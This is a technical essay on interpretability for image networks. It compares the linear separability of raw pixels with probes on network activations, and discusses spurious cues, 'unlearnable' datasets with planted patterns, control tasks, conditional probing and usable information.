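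Their model imitates V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. It turns a photograph grey, evens out the local contrast and applies 96 filters, one for each combination of 16 orientations and six stripe widths. Each filter responds strongly where the photograph contains edges or stripes that match its pattern. The model then sets negative responses to zero, caps large ones and evens out the responses again, and a linear classifier uses the result to pick the category. The model has no mechanism for recognising an object despite changes in its position, size or orientation.

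The model still chose the right category 61% of the time with 15 training photographs per category and 67% with 30, matching or beating five published recognition systems. The researchers checked that no image appeared in both the training and test sets, and that the model's accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the labels.

These figures are not separability scores, because the linear classifier received filter responses, which are a non-linear function of the pixels. The study's closest equivalent is a control that gave the same kind of classifier raw grey pixels. It was right 16.1% of the time with 15 training photographs per category and 17.3% with 30. By the rough conversion used earlier for CIFAR-10, 17.3% corresponds to about 77% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no test for a single category, and the filter model's 67% to about 93%. A linear model on grey pixels would therefore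 seem to read objects fairly well.

Pinto and colleagues suspected that regularities in the Caltech-101 photographs helped the filter model classify them. Backgrounds vary strongly with the category, and because a person framed most of the shots, objects do not appear at random places and sizes. To remove these regularities, they rendered three-dimensional models of cars and planes and tested whether the same filter model could tell the two apart. They drew each object's position, size and pose at random within limits, and widened the limits step by step.

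Accuracy fell quickly as the limits widened and eventually reached chance, even though telling two categories apart should be far easier than telling 102 apart. One version of the test used white-noise backgrounds, which carry no information about the category, so the loss of a background cue cannot explain the fall. The experiment does not show how much of the success on Caltech-101 came from backgrounds and how much from framing.

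The result also bears on the synthetic trains, whose score of 0.52 could reflect either moving parts or too few training images. Pinto and colleagues usually trained on 100 images per category, and using 1,530 instead raised accuracy at one of the harder settings by only 2.7%. Variation in the images therefore limited their model more than the amount of data did. A linear model on pixels depends even more on features staying in fixed places in the frame, so movement is a likelier cause of the trains' low score than too few images, although their study used different images and a different input.

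*A High-Throughput Screening Approach*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses the filter model as a baseline and describes its accuracy as "a lower bound on the amount of trivial regularity" in a test set. A separability score can be used the same way. If a weighted sum of pixels scores 0.84, a probe's score of 0.86 on the same images is little evidence of what the network adds.

### Faint patterns added to every image

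It is hard to tell which cue a classifier used in ordinary photographs, but in "unlearnable" datasets researchers add a cue themselves, so they know its exact form and strength. These datasets are meant to stop companies from training on pictures that people post online. The owner of the pictures changes every pixel value slightly, typically by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, in a way that depends on the image's label. A network trained on the altered images learns the added pattern and then fails on unaltered photographs.

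Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, examined five kinds of pattern that other groups had built by different methods. They subtracted the original CIFAR-10 photographs to isolate the patterns, then trained a linear model to predict the category from each pattern. Its training accuracy was 100% on four of the five kinds and 91.5% on the fifth, compared with 49.9% for the same kind of model on the original photographs. CIFAR-10 has too many images for a linear model to fit arbitrary labels, so these scores show a real regularity even though they were measured on the training data.

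They then tried the reverse, generating random patterns that a linear model can separate by design and adding them to the photographs. A network trained on the altered photographs classified 13.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 94.7% for one trained on the originals. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) designs its patterns using only linear classifiers.

Accuracy on whole images matters more for a separability score than accuracy on the pattern alone. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) measured whole-image accuracy in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* by training linear models on altered CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the models' training accuracy for three kinds of pattern at increasing strength.

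| Largest change to a pixel (of 255 levels) | Random blocks | Pattern that minimises training error | Pattern built to resist countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| 1 | 67.9% | 76.6% | 55.4% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 93.2% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 69.0% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 78.5% |

A faint pattern can dominate because its effect adds up over thousands of pixels. Suppose each category c has its own pattern v_c, in which every value is +ε or −ε at random. A linear model can use the patterns themselves as weights and pick the category with the largest sum. For a photograph x of category y, the sums for the right category and for a wrong one are

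$$v_y\cdot(x+v_y)=v_y\cdot x+d\varepsilon^2,\qquad v_c\cdot(x+v_y)=v_c\cdot x+v_c\cdot v_y.$$

The term dε² grows in proportion to the number of pixel values d. The other terms are sums of random signs, which grow only with the square root of d, so in large enough images the correct category almost always gets the highest score. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an explicit bound on the probability. The bound guarantees nothing for images as small as CIFAR-10's, but when they tested these weights on 50,000 altered photographs, 49,963 were classified correctly.

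The same arithmetic shows that a very faint pattern can distort the score for a yes-or-no concept. Suppose that images with the concept carry a pattern of this kind, that the others carry its negative, and that nothing else in the pixels is correlated with the label. Suppose also that the photographs vary like independent noise with a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels. By the formula for a fixed pattern in noise, a pattern only one brightness level strong gives a linear model trained on 500 images an accuracy of 61% at 32 × 32 pixels and 98% at 224 × 224. Real photographs are not independent noise, so the exact figures would differ, but the pattern would still be easier to detect in larger images. Nobody suspects the 2025 study's datasets of containing planted patterns, but a similar trace could arise by accident if images with a concept came from one source and those without it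 from another, since sources differ in how they resize and compress images.

Testing on held-out images from the same dataset doesn't reveal the problem, because those images carry the pattern too. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs altered with five kinds of pattern. The networks were right at least 99.9% of the time on new photographs with the pattern, but only 10% to 15% of the time on new photographs without it, where guessing gives 10%.

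Inspecting a linear model's weights can reveal such a cue. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, trained linear models on altered photographs and displayed the weights as images. Where every image of a category carried the same pattern, the weights nearly matched that pattern, whereas weights trained on the original photographs looked like blurred versions of the categories. Shifting and flipping the images at random during training can also reveal a cue. Zhu and colleagues report that this ordinary augmentation easily breaks the linear separability of altered datasets, although Yu and colleagues made patterns that survive it by building them from uniform 8 × 8 blocks.

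Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also removed the cue by subtracting from each image whatever lay along the linear model's ten sets of weights, then trained a network on the remainder. When the cue was a random-noise pattern for each category, the subtraction raised the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 10.0% to 90.4%, so the altered images still contained the information needed to recognise the objects. The same subtraction on unaltered photographs lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 90.2%, so most of the information needed to recognise objects lies outside the directions a linear model uses.

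A dataset with a low separability score can still contain misleading cues that a network could pick up. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested eleven kinds of planted pattern, and ten were almost perfectly separable. The exception was an autoregressive pattern, in which each value depends on its neighbours. A linear model fitted to this pattern alone reached 39.6% accuracy, less than the 53.9% it reached on the original photographs. Yet a network trained on images with the pattern classified only 13.8% of ordinary photographs correctly.

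The studies also report different linear training accuracies for unaltered CIFAR-10 (46.5%, 49.9% and 53.9%). Zhu and colleagues define their "linear separability rate" as the highest accuracy that any linear model can reach, but their 46.5% cannot be that maximum, since another linear model did better on the same images. The seven-point gap comes from how each group trained its model, which the 2025 probing study leaves out of its description of the separability score.

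### Probes trained without the concept

Misleading cues also affect probes on a network's activations, and researchers have measured how much of a probe's accuracy may depend on them. *Probing the Probes* trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings, on activations from ResNet50, a network trained on ImageNet. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without. All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, as expected when there are far more activations than images. Their average accuracy on 200 new images per concept was 81%.

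The researchers then built a second probe for each concept from the first one's mistakes. For "horse", they ran the first probe over images without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing one. They used these 50 as the positive examples for a new probe, so its training set contained no horses. The new probes averaged 74% on the original task, and their advantage over guessing was about three quarters that of the original probes.

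A concept's two probes also had similar weights. The cosine similarity between two sets of weights is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.62 for the two probes, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which occur in the same rooms. The paper concludes that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that help predict a concept but are not necessary for it.

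That conclusion is probably right in direction, but 74% overstates the share due to wrong cues. An image that a probe mistakes for a horse may show a cow, which shares real features of horses such as fur and four legs. Some images labelled as lacking an object may contain it. The similarity of 0.62 results partly from how the probes were trained, because the first probe determined the second one's positive examples and, in the published procedure, both used the same negative examples.

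The paper proposes three further measures of whether a probe has learned the intended concept, and they avoid some of these problems.

"Hard accuracy" is the probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random ones that never contain the concept. This is the test already mentioned for horses on pastures.

The segmentation score measures where the evidence for the concept comes from. The weighted sum that a linear probe computes is a total over positions in the image, so each position p makes a contribution φ_p, which includes an equal share of the threshold. The score is the fraction of all positive contributions that fall on the object:

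$$S=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{object}}\max(\phi_p,0)}{\sum_{p}\max(\phi_p,0)}.$$

Augmentation robustness measures how much a harmless change to the image, such as flipping it, moves the activations along the probe's weights. If z and z′ are the activations before and after the change, and the weights w have length 1, the robustness is

$$R=1-\text{average of }\frac{|w\cdot(z-z')|}{\lVert z-z'\rVert}.$$

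The table compares several kinds of probe, each trained on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. The figures are averages over five repetitions. The ordinary probe's accuracy is slightly higher here than in the experiment with false positives.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
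| Difference between class averages | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Trained to match object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Logistic regression, same weight at every position | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Object outlines, same weight at every position | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

With random backgrounds, logistic regression keeps less than a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Part of the drop may come from the network, which was not trained on objects pasted onto unrelated scenes and may represent them poorly. But the probes trained on outlines do better on these images, despite their lower accuracy on ordinary images, so the activations still contain some information about the objects that the ordinary probe does not use.

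The other two measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a probe's evidence were spread evenly over the image, its segmentation score would equal the object's share of the image, so 0.161 might be poor for a building and good for a distant dog. The robustness scores all look high because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 100,000 activations, random weights would score about 0.997, so a score of 0.938 shows that changing the background does affect the probe's output.

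With more training images, logistic regression became steadily more accurate, but the rule based on the difference between class averages barely improved. The paper explains that a cue that appears in 99 of 100 images with the concept keeps almost its full weight in an average, however clearly the remaining image contradicts it. The simple averaging rule used in the earlier pixel calculations has the same weakness.

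Two of these measures apply directly to a linear model on pixels, because its output is also a sum over positions. With the boxes that come with the traffic signs, the segmentation score would show whether the evidence for "triangular" comes from the sign or from the margin around it. Maps of the contributions can reveal cues that nobody thought to test. In *Probing the Probes*, the probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. A linear model on pixels could learn this rule even more easily, since its weights can directly measure brightness in a fixed corner.

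### Training against a stand-in

Replacing backgrounds tests for background cues in general. A more direct way to test for one suspected cue is to use negative examples that contain the cue but not the concept. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* while tracing which training images lead a network to learn a concept.

One of their concepts was a change from high to low spatial frequency, such as where fur meets a smooth background. For positive examples, they used the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated units in another network already known to respond to such changes, and for negative examples they used random photographs. But any image with a change from fine to coarse texture also contains a boundary, so a probe could succeed by detecting boundaries.

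Konz and colleagues therefore trained new probes to distinguish the high-to-low changes from images that strongly activated 57 boundary and curve detectors. These probes were about 75% to 90% accurate, depending on the layer, and did best in the second of the network's four main stages. They concluded that their original probes could tell high-to-low changes from simpler boundaries and curves.

The evidence is weaker than these accuracies suggest. The validation set had only 20 images, so the standard error at 80% is about 9 percentage points, and guessing would reach 75% or more about one time in 48. The results also don't establish what the original probes detect. The new probes succeeded after training on boundary images, so the activations contain something that distinguishes the two kinds of image, but the original probes were trained against random photographs and did not need to use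 it. A direct test would be to run the original probes unchanged on the boundary images and count how often they detect the concept.

The same check would work for a separability score. A linear model that appears to recognise ships, for example, could be tested on photographs of empty water. Unlike a random background, such a stand-in removes only one cue, so other cues that nobody suspected could still affect the score.

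### The difference between a cue and the concept

A high separability score establishes that some weighted sum of pixel values goes with the label in images collected this way. The concept is only one possible source of that sum, and a simple calculation shows why accuracy alone cannot identify it. If a cue appears in a share p₁ of the images with the concept and a share p₀ of those without it, a model that reads only the cue has an accuracy on a balanced test of

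$$\frac12+\frac12(p_1-p_0).$$

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.1, the model scores 0.9. A model that reads the concept itself but makes a random mistake on one image in ten also scores 0.9. Their scores differ only when computed separately for each combination of concept and cue.

| Test images | Model that reads only the cue | Model that reads the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and cue | 100% | 90% |
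| Concept without cue | 0% | 90% |
| Cue without concept | 0% | 90% |
| Neither | 100% | 90% |

If all four groups were the same size, the first model would fall to 50% and the second would stay at 90%. Ordinary test sets rarely allow this comparison. A balanced test set of 100 images with these shares has only five that show the concept without the cue and five that show the cue without the concept. Datasets with added patterns have none, since every image of a category carries its pattern. Images of the missing combinations have to come from elsewhere, such as new photographs, pasted backgrounds or a program that draws the objects.

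## Comparing the pixel score with probes inside a network

Comparing a probe's accuracy with the separability score gives an estimate of how much a network's layers add to what a linear model can read from the pixels. The conclusions the comparison can support depend on how probe accuracy changes from layer to layer and on which other baselines accompany the score.

### How accuracy changes with depth

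Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on the raw image and after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The probes predicted the 1,000 classes the network was trained on.

| Probe position | Channels | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 3 | 99% |
| After block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

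The error falls at almost every step. On the raw image, the probe is right about 1% of the time, ten times as often as guessing. But it probably didn't receive the whole image. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (the outputs of one pattern detector at every position) over all positions, which would reduce a photograph to three numbers, its average red, green and blue. The probe after the last block received 2,048 numbers, so some of the improvement may come from having more inputs.

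Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended this kind of measurement from classes to concepts. They trained linear probes to separate images of a concept from random images, and called a probe's weights a concept activation vector. Probes for colours were accurate at every layer, while those for objects and people became more accurate in higher layers. They took this as support for the view that low layers detect simple features and higher layers combine them. But their curves cover only the network's layers, so they do not show whether colours were already readable from the raw pixels.

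Probe accuracy follows a less even pattern in newer networks. Theodoridis and colleagues (2026) probed six small vision-language models, each made up of a vision encoder that processes the image and a language model that writes the answer. Probes for the presence of a pedestrian were at chance in the first layers of the encoder and nearly perfect by the middle-to-late layers, provided the pedestrian was within 20 metres. Accuracy was lower at 30 metres, where a pedestrian fills a box of 49 × 92 pixels in a 1920 × 1080 image, or 0.2% of the area. So even a concept as concrete as "pedestrian" can be unreadable in the first layers, and how well probes read it later depends on distance.

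Other concepts became readable much later. When probes had to tell which of a truck's blinkers was on, their accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0, stayed near zero throughout the encoder. At short distances, it then jumped from about 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. This pattern arises partly because the researchers averaged the activations over all positions, which removes the difference between left and right. When they averaged the left and right halves of the image separately, probes in the encoder of one model reached about 85% at five metres. The positions of the activations already carried the information, and the language model later turned it into a form that averaging does not remove.

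### The score as layer zero

The separability score a_0 can be the first point on a curve of probe accuracies, where a_k is the accuracy of a probe after layer k. The curve a_0, a_1, a_2 and so on shows how much each layer raises or lowers linear readability.

The pixel score can serve as layer zero on a probe curve only if nothing but the layer changes between the points. The pixel model needs the same training and test images as the probes, the same penalty on large weights and the same treatment of positions. A pixel model that keeps position information has an advantage over a probe on averaged activations, and a disadvantage if it has many more weights to learn from the same images. The 2025 study does not report these details, so one cannot simply place its six scores at the start of its probes' curves.

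### Position, size and pose in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have made a similar comparison in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, with pixels as one of the controls. They used 5,760 images of 64 three-dimensional objects in eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces. Each object had a random position, size and pose, within limits, and appeared on a randomly chosen photograph, so the background was unrelated to the category. The researchers trained linear classifiers and regressions on responses from V4, a middle stage of visual processing, and from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage known for its role in recognising objects.

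IT encoded every property they measured more explicitly than the earlier areas did, including object position, which people often consider a low-level feature. The researchers also compared these areas with a model of V1 and with the raw pixels. They said lower-level representations had effectively no decoding power for size, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio.

Position can be hard to read from pixels, even though each pixel has a position, but it is easy on a black background. If a white square of fixed size moves from left to right, a linear model can multiply each pixel by its column number and add the products. The total is proportional to the position of the square's centre.

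A linear model can fail to read an object's position from raw pixels when the background varies. Suppose the object is darker than its surroundings as often as it is lighter, by the same amounts. The light and dark versions then cancel, so the average image is the same for every position. Position is therefore uncorrelated with every pixel, and the best linear estimate is the same for every image. A non-linear model can still find the object, for example by using the size of the contrast regardless of its sign. Even a concept as simple as "the object is on the left" can therefore have a low pixel score because of the backgrounds.

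The researchers also trained a neural network to categorise photographs and found the same pattern across its layers. Every property was easiest to read from the top hidden layer, although the network was trained only to predict the category. Position and size became easier to read as a by-product of this training, so a successful probe for them did not show that the network's categorisation depended on them.

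### What the four combinations allow one to conclude

A researcher who has both numbers for a concept will find one of four combinations.

| Pixel score | Probe accuracy | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A linear cue is available before and after the layers | Whether the network did anything to extract the concept |
| Low | High | The layers made the concept easier to read | Whether training was responsible, or the network's design |
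| High | Low | The layers made a linear cue harder to read | Whether the information is gone or only non-linear |
| Low | Low | Neither model found a linear rule that works on new images | Whether the concept is absent, mislabelled or short of training images |

Traffic sign colours probably score high both with a linear model on raw pixels and with a probe inside the network. A layer that only shuffled the pixels would give the same result, so a high probe score here is weak evidence that the network has done any processing. The probe may also rely on a different cue from the pixel model, as the earlier experiments with swapped backgrounds suggest.

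The synthetic trains are the clearest case of a low score with accurate probes. Their average score is 0.52, while a probe for "long wagon" reached 0.98 in the network trained on Type C trains. The differences in training data are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The network's layers must have helped extract the concept, because the probe was too simple to do so alone.

A high pixel score is harder to interpret when the probe does poorly. The network may have discarded the concept, as one trained to ignore colour could, or the layer may be so wide that the probe overfits. Alain and Bengio report that one layer of Inception v3, another image network, has 426,320 activations, while the network's input of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. With a few hundred training images, a probe on that layer could do worse than a linear model on the pixels even if the layer had lost no information.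 Refitting the probe with more images, or on a random subset of the activations, would help to distinguish these explanations.

None of the four combinations shows that the network uses the concept. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder can read an object's identity from the retina, but this does not mean that the retina recognises objects. The paper also cites an experiment in which probes could read a property that had no bearing on the task, because the researchers had added it at random to half of the inputs.

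Finding out whether a network uses a concept requires changing its activations and observing the output. Theodoridis and colleagues added a probe's weights to their models' activations, or subtracted them, while the models described an image. When they subtracted the weights for "pedestrian", one model left the person out of its description but still described the road and the barn correctly. The method failed for the direction in which a pedestrian or bicycle was moving, which the probes had also read poorly. Changing the output in this way is much better evidence that a network uses a concept than a probe's accuracy is, although a large enough change to the activations along some direction may alter the output even if the network rarely relies on that direction.

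### Why subtracting the two accuracies misleads

The probe's accuracy minus the pixel score is hard to compare across concepts. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible difference depends on the pixel score. It is 0.16 for the traffic signs, which have a pixel score of 0.84, and 0.48 for the trains.

Suppose that probes reached 0.99 on the signs and 0.95 on the trains. The gains would be 0.15 and 0.43, which makes the train network look almost three times as useful. Yet on the signs the error has fallen from 16% to 1%, and on the trains from 48% to 5%. One can instead calculate the share of the remaining error that the network removed,

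$$\frac{a_k-a_0}{1-a_0},$$

which is 94% for the signs and 90% for the trains. The order is now reversed. Neither calculation is the correct one, because a step from 0.95 to 0.99 and a step from 0.52 to 0.56 are not obviously equal or unequal amounts of progress.

Wrong labels further lower the highest accuracy a probe can reach. If 18% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect probe scores only 0.82, and its gain over a high pixel score almost disappears. Reporting both accuracies with their standard errors is safer than reporting only their difference.

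### An untrained network as the baseline

A low pixel score with an accurate probe shows that the network's layers made the concept easier to read, but not that training was responsible. An untrained network with the same design and random weights also has non-linear steps, which can be enough to make a concept readable. In the set of bars with reversed contrast, no linear model gets more than 75% right on the pixels. After the images pass through enough units that have random weights and replace negative sums with zero, a linear model can separate all twelve.

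Alain and Bengio observed this effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, its random layers reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%, and the largest improvement came at the first step that replaces negative values with zero. The network's design therefore accounts for the difference between the pixel score and a probe's score on the untrained network, and training accounts for any change after that.

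The baseline can be misleading if the probe fails. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) compared three versions of an image network: one with random weights, one that had memorised completely random labels, and one trained normally on photographs of textures. They fitted linear regressions to an early layer to predict properties such as the share of cyan pixels, then tested them on 376 new images. The mean squared error for cyan was 0.070 in the normal network, 0.032 in the memorising network and about 200,000 in the random one.

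They conclude that training drastically improves the prediction, but the random network's error of 200,000 is not a fair measure of what its layer contains. A share of pixels lies between 0 and 100%, so always answering 50 would give a squared error of at most 2,500, even in percentage points. The regression must have broken down, perhaps because nothing limited the size of its weights. The comparison between the two trained networks is more informative. Cyan was at least as readable in the network trained only on arbitrary labels, so readable colours do not mean that a network has learned a sensible task.

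### Control tasks with random labels

An accurate probe may also have learned the task by itself, with little help from the representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this for probes on language models. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories.

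To build the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. If "walk" drew the tag for adjectives, it counted as an adjective in every sentence. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

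A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It was far better at memorising but barely more accurate on the real tags. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point. The small neural network among the probes in the 2025 image study also has ten hidden units.

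Control tasks can change the conclusion we draw from comparing a trained network with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang applied linear probes to the two layers of ELMo, a model that represents each word in the context of its sentence. Their baseline kept ELMo's word representations but processed the context with random weights.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
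| Untrained context layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 2 barely beats the random baseline in accuracy, but this doesn't show that it has learned almost nothing about parts of speech, because all three accuracies are within four points of the 100% ceiling. Selectivity separates them by more than ten points. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech and is easiest to read in the untrained layers. A probe on layer 2 can rely less on word identity, so it must use something the model has learned.

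Control tasks have drawn two main criticisms. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are too artificial. Real words are ambiguous, but in a control task each word has one tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that the control score depends on the probe alone. Replacing a trained language model with a random one substantially reduced control accuracy for all three probing methods tested. In Hewitt and Liang's table, control accuracy rises for the untrained layers, so the effect can go either way. Low selectivity may mean that the probe memorises easily, or that the representation makes individual words easy to tell apart. Control tasks are still in use. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) also assigns random part-of-speech tags to words.

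The idea needs adapting for images, because photographs do not repeat the way words do. If every photograph received its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new photographs, so the control accuracy would always be 0.5 and selectivity would add nothing to the ordinary accuracy. The random labels have to belong to something that recurs in both the training and the test images. For traffic signs this is the type of sign, as in the random groups suggested earlier, and for the bird photographs it could be the species. If a probe for a random half of the 200 species did about as well as one for "yellow belly", the "yellow belly" probe might be recognising species.

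### What a layer adds beyond the pixels

Subtracting a baseline can also mislead when the baseline and the layer get different images right, and rescaling does not fix this. Suppose a linear model on pixels reads a concept perfectly in 80% of the images and guesses in the other 20%, while a probe on some layer reads it perfectly in only that 20% and guesses in the rest. The pixel model is right 90% of the time and the probe 60%, so the difference is −0.3, even though the layer holds exactly the information the pixel model lacks.

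Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both inputs. Applied to images, their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the pixels and the activations joined into one long list, [x; h].
2. Train another on the pixels joined to a list of zeros, [x; 0], which adds no information.
3. Subtract the performance of the second probe from that of the first.

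In the example, a linear probe on both inputs can add the two sums. Wherever one sum is uninformative and close to zero, the other determines the prediction, so the joint probe is always right. The layer therefore adds a conditional gain of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on language models. Their baseline was the representation of each word before any context is added. They measured performance in bits of usable information, which is based on how much a probe reduces uncertainty about the label. The table compares ordinary subtraction with conditional probing for the two layers of ELMo.

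| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 2 has a fifth less information about parts of speech than layer 1 when measured by subtraction, but a tenth less when measured by conditional probing. In the twelve-layer model RoBERTa, subtraction showed this information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the baseline faded, while the information that came from context remained. For names and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend.

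The same could happen with images. A probe's accuracy for "red ground" might fall in the later layers because they no longer encode the raw colour, even if they still encode what the network has computed about signs that are off-centre or in shadow. Subtracting the pixel score from the probe's accuracy would then show a decline that conditional probing would not.

With 500 images, the joint probe is hard to train because it has to learn a weight for each of 150,528 pixel values as well as for the activations. Noise in the pixel weights could hide the layer's contribution, and the measured gain could even be negative. One remedy is to fit the pixel model separately and give the probe only its weighted sum, a single number, together with the activations. The sum for each training image must come from a model that did not train on that image, because a linear model fits its own 500 training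 images perfectly and its sums there would look far more reliable than they are. The result is then the gain over one pixel model, not over everything a linear model could find in the pixels. Hewitt and colleagues' theory concerns the best probe of a given kind, not how many images it takes to find that probe, so it does not cover this problem.

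## Measures that separate how much information there is from how easy it is to read

Conditional probing measures what a layer adds for a linear model. The layer cannot add information about a concept beyond what the image already holds, because the network computes its activations from the image, and computing on data cannot increase the information it holds about anything else (the data-processing inequality). The separability score measures only how easily a linear model can use the information in the pixels, so a low score cannot mean that the pixels hold less information about a concept than a later layer does.

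### The image as the upper limit

The mutual information I(c; x) is the number of bits by which knowing the image x reduces the uncertainty about the label c. When half the images have the concept, the uncertainty starts at one bit, so an image can provide at most one bit. Alain and Bengio give the example of a network that decides whether a picture of the savannah contains a lion.

Let h be the activations at some layer. The information that the image and the activations jointly hold about the label splits in two ways:

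$$I(c;x)+I(c;h\mid x)=I(c;h)+I(c;x\mid h).$$

The bar means "given". The network computes h from x, so h adds nothing once x is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right is never negative. Therefore

$$I(c;h)\le I(c;x).$$

Training does not remove this limit. A network's weights hold knowledge from other images that can help decode a new one, but the information about the concept must already be in the new image.

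Information in this sense does not depend on how hard it is to decode. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* points out that scrambling an image's pixels or encrypting it reversibly leaves its information content unchanged, though people find the original much easier to understand. A linear model does just as well when trained on images whose pixels are all scrambled the same way, but it would fail completely on well-encrypted images.

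Accuracy puts a floor under the information. If some classifier is right on a share a of balanced test images, a standard result known as Fano's inequality gives

$$I(c;x)\ge 1-H(a),\qquad H(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

The traffic signs' accuracy of 0.84 implies at least 0.37 bits of information about the concept, while the trains' 0.52 implies only about 0.001 bits. But the probe that read "long wagon" inside a network had an accuracy of 0.98, which implies at least 0.86 bits on a balanced test. By the data-processing inequality, the pixels must contain at least that much information. A probe deep in a network can therefore show that a concept is present in images even when a linear model reads almost nothing from their pixels.

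*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures what each layer loses, without concept labels, by training a decoder to reconstruct the layer's input, patch by patch, from its output. According to its review of earlier reconstruction work, shallow layers preserve photographic detail and deeper layers keep progressively more invariant content. The amount of information therefore falls with depth, while linear probes become more accurate on the network's own classes.

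### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on the reader as well as on the data. They start from a predictive family V, the set of models that the reader may use. Each model f takes an input and returns a probability for each possible label. The family must also let the reader ignore the input, which a linear model can do by setting its weights to zero. The uncertainty left after reading x is the smallest average penalty that any model in the family can achieve:

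$$H_V(c\mid x)=\inf_{f\in V}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](c)\big].$$

The penalty is small when the model gives the true label a high probability. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no input,

$$I_V(x\to c)=H_V(c)-H_V(c\mid x).$$

If V contains every possible model, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed normal error, it equals R² (the share of variance explained) times the variance of the label. Usable information is never negative, and it is zero when x and c are independent. Computation can create usable information, but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, the ciphertext is as informative as the plain text, but a reader with realistic computing power gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

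For the twelve 3 × 3 bars with reversed contrast, the pixels determine the direction, so the total information is one bit. Both classes have the same average image, so the usable information for a logistic regression is zero. We can replace each image with the sum of squared differences between vertical neighbours, which is 0 for every vertical bar and 3 or 6 for every horizontal one. A logistic regression can separate these values with arbitrarily high confidence, so the usable information rises to one bit, while the total information stays the same.

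A separability score is an accuracy, which can rank concepts differently from usable information. The best linear classifier reaches 99.8% accuracy on white bars on a 224 × 224 grid, yet the linear usable information is zero because the class averages are equal. A faint fixed pattern in independent noise has about 0.045 bits, although a linear classifier reads it with only 60% accuracy. The rankings differ because accuracy counts every mistake equally, while the logarithmic penalty grows with the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. On the bars, that penalty cancels everything the linear rule gains. Reports should therefore state whether a score is an accuracy or a reduction in penalty.

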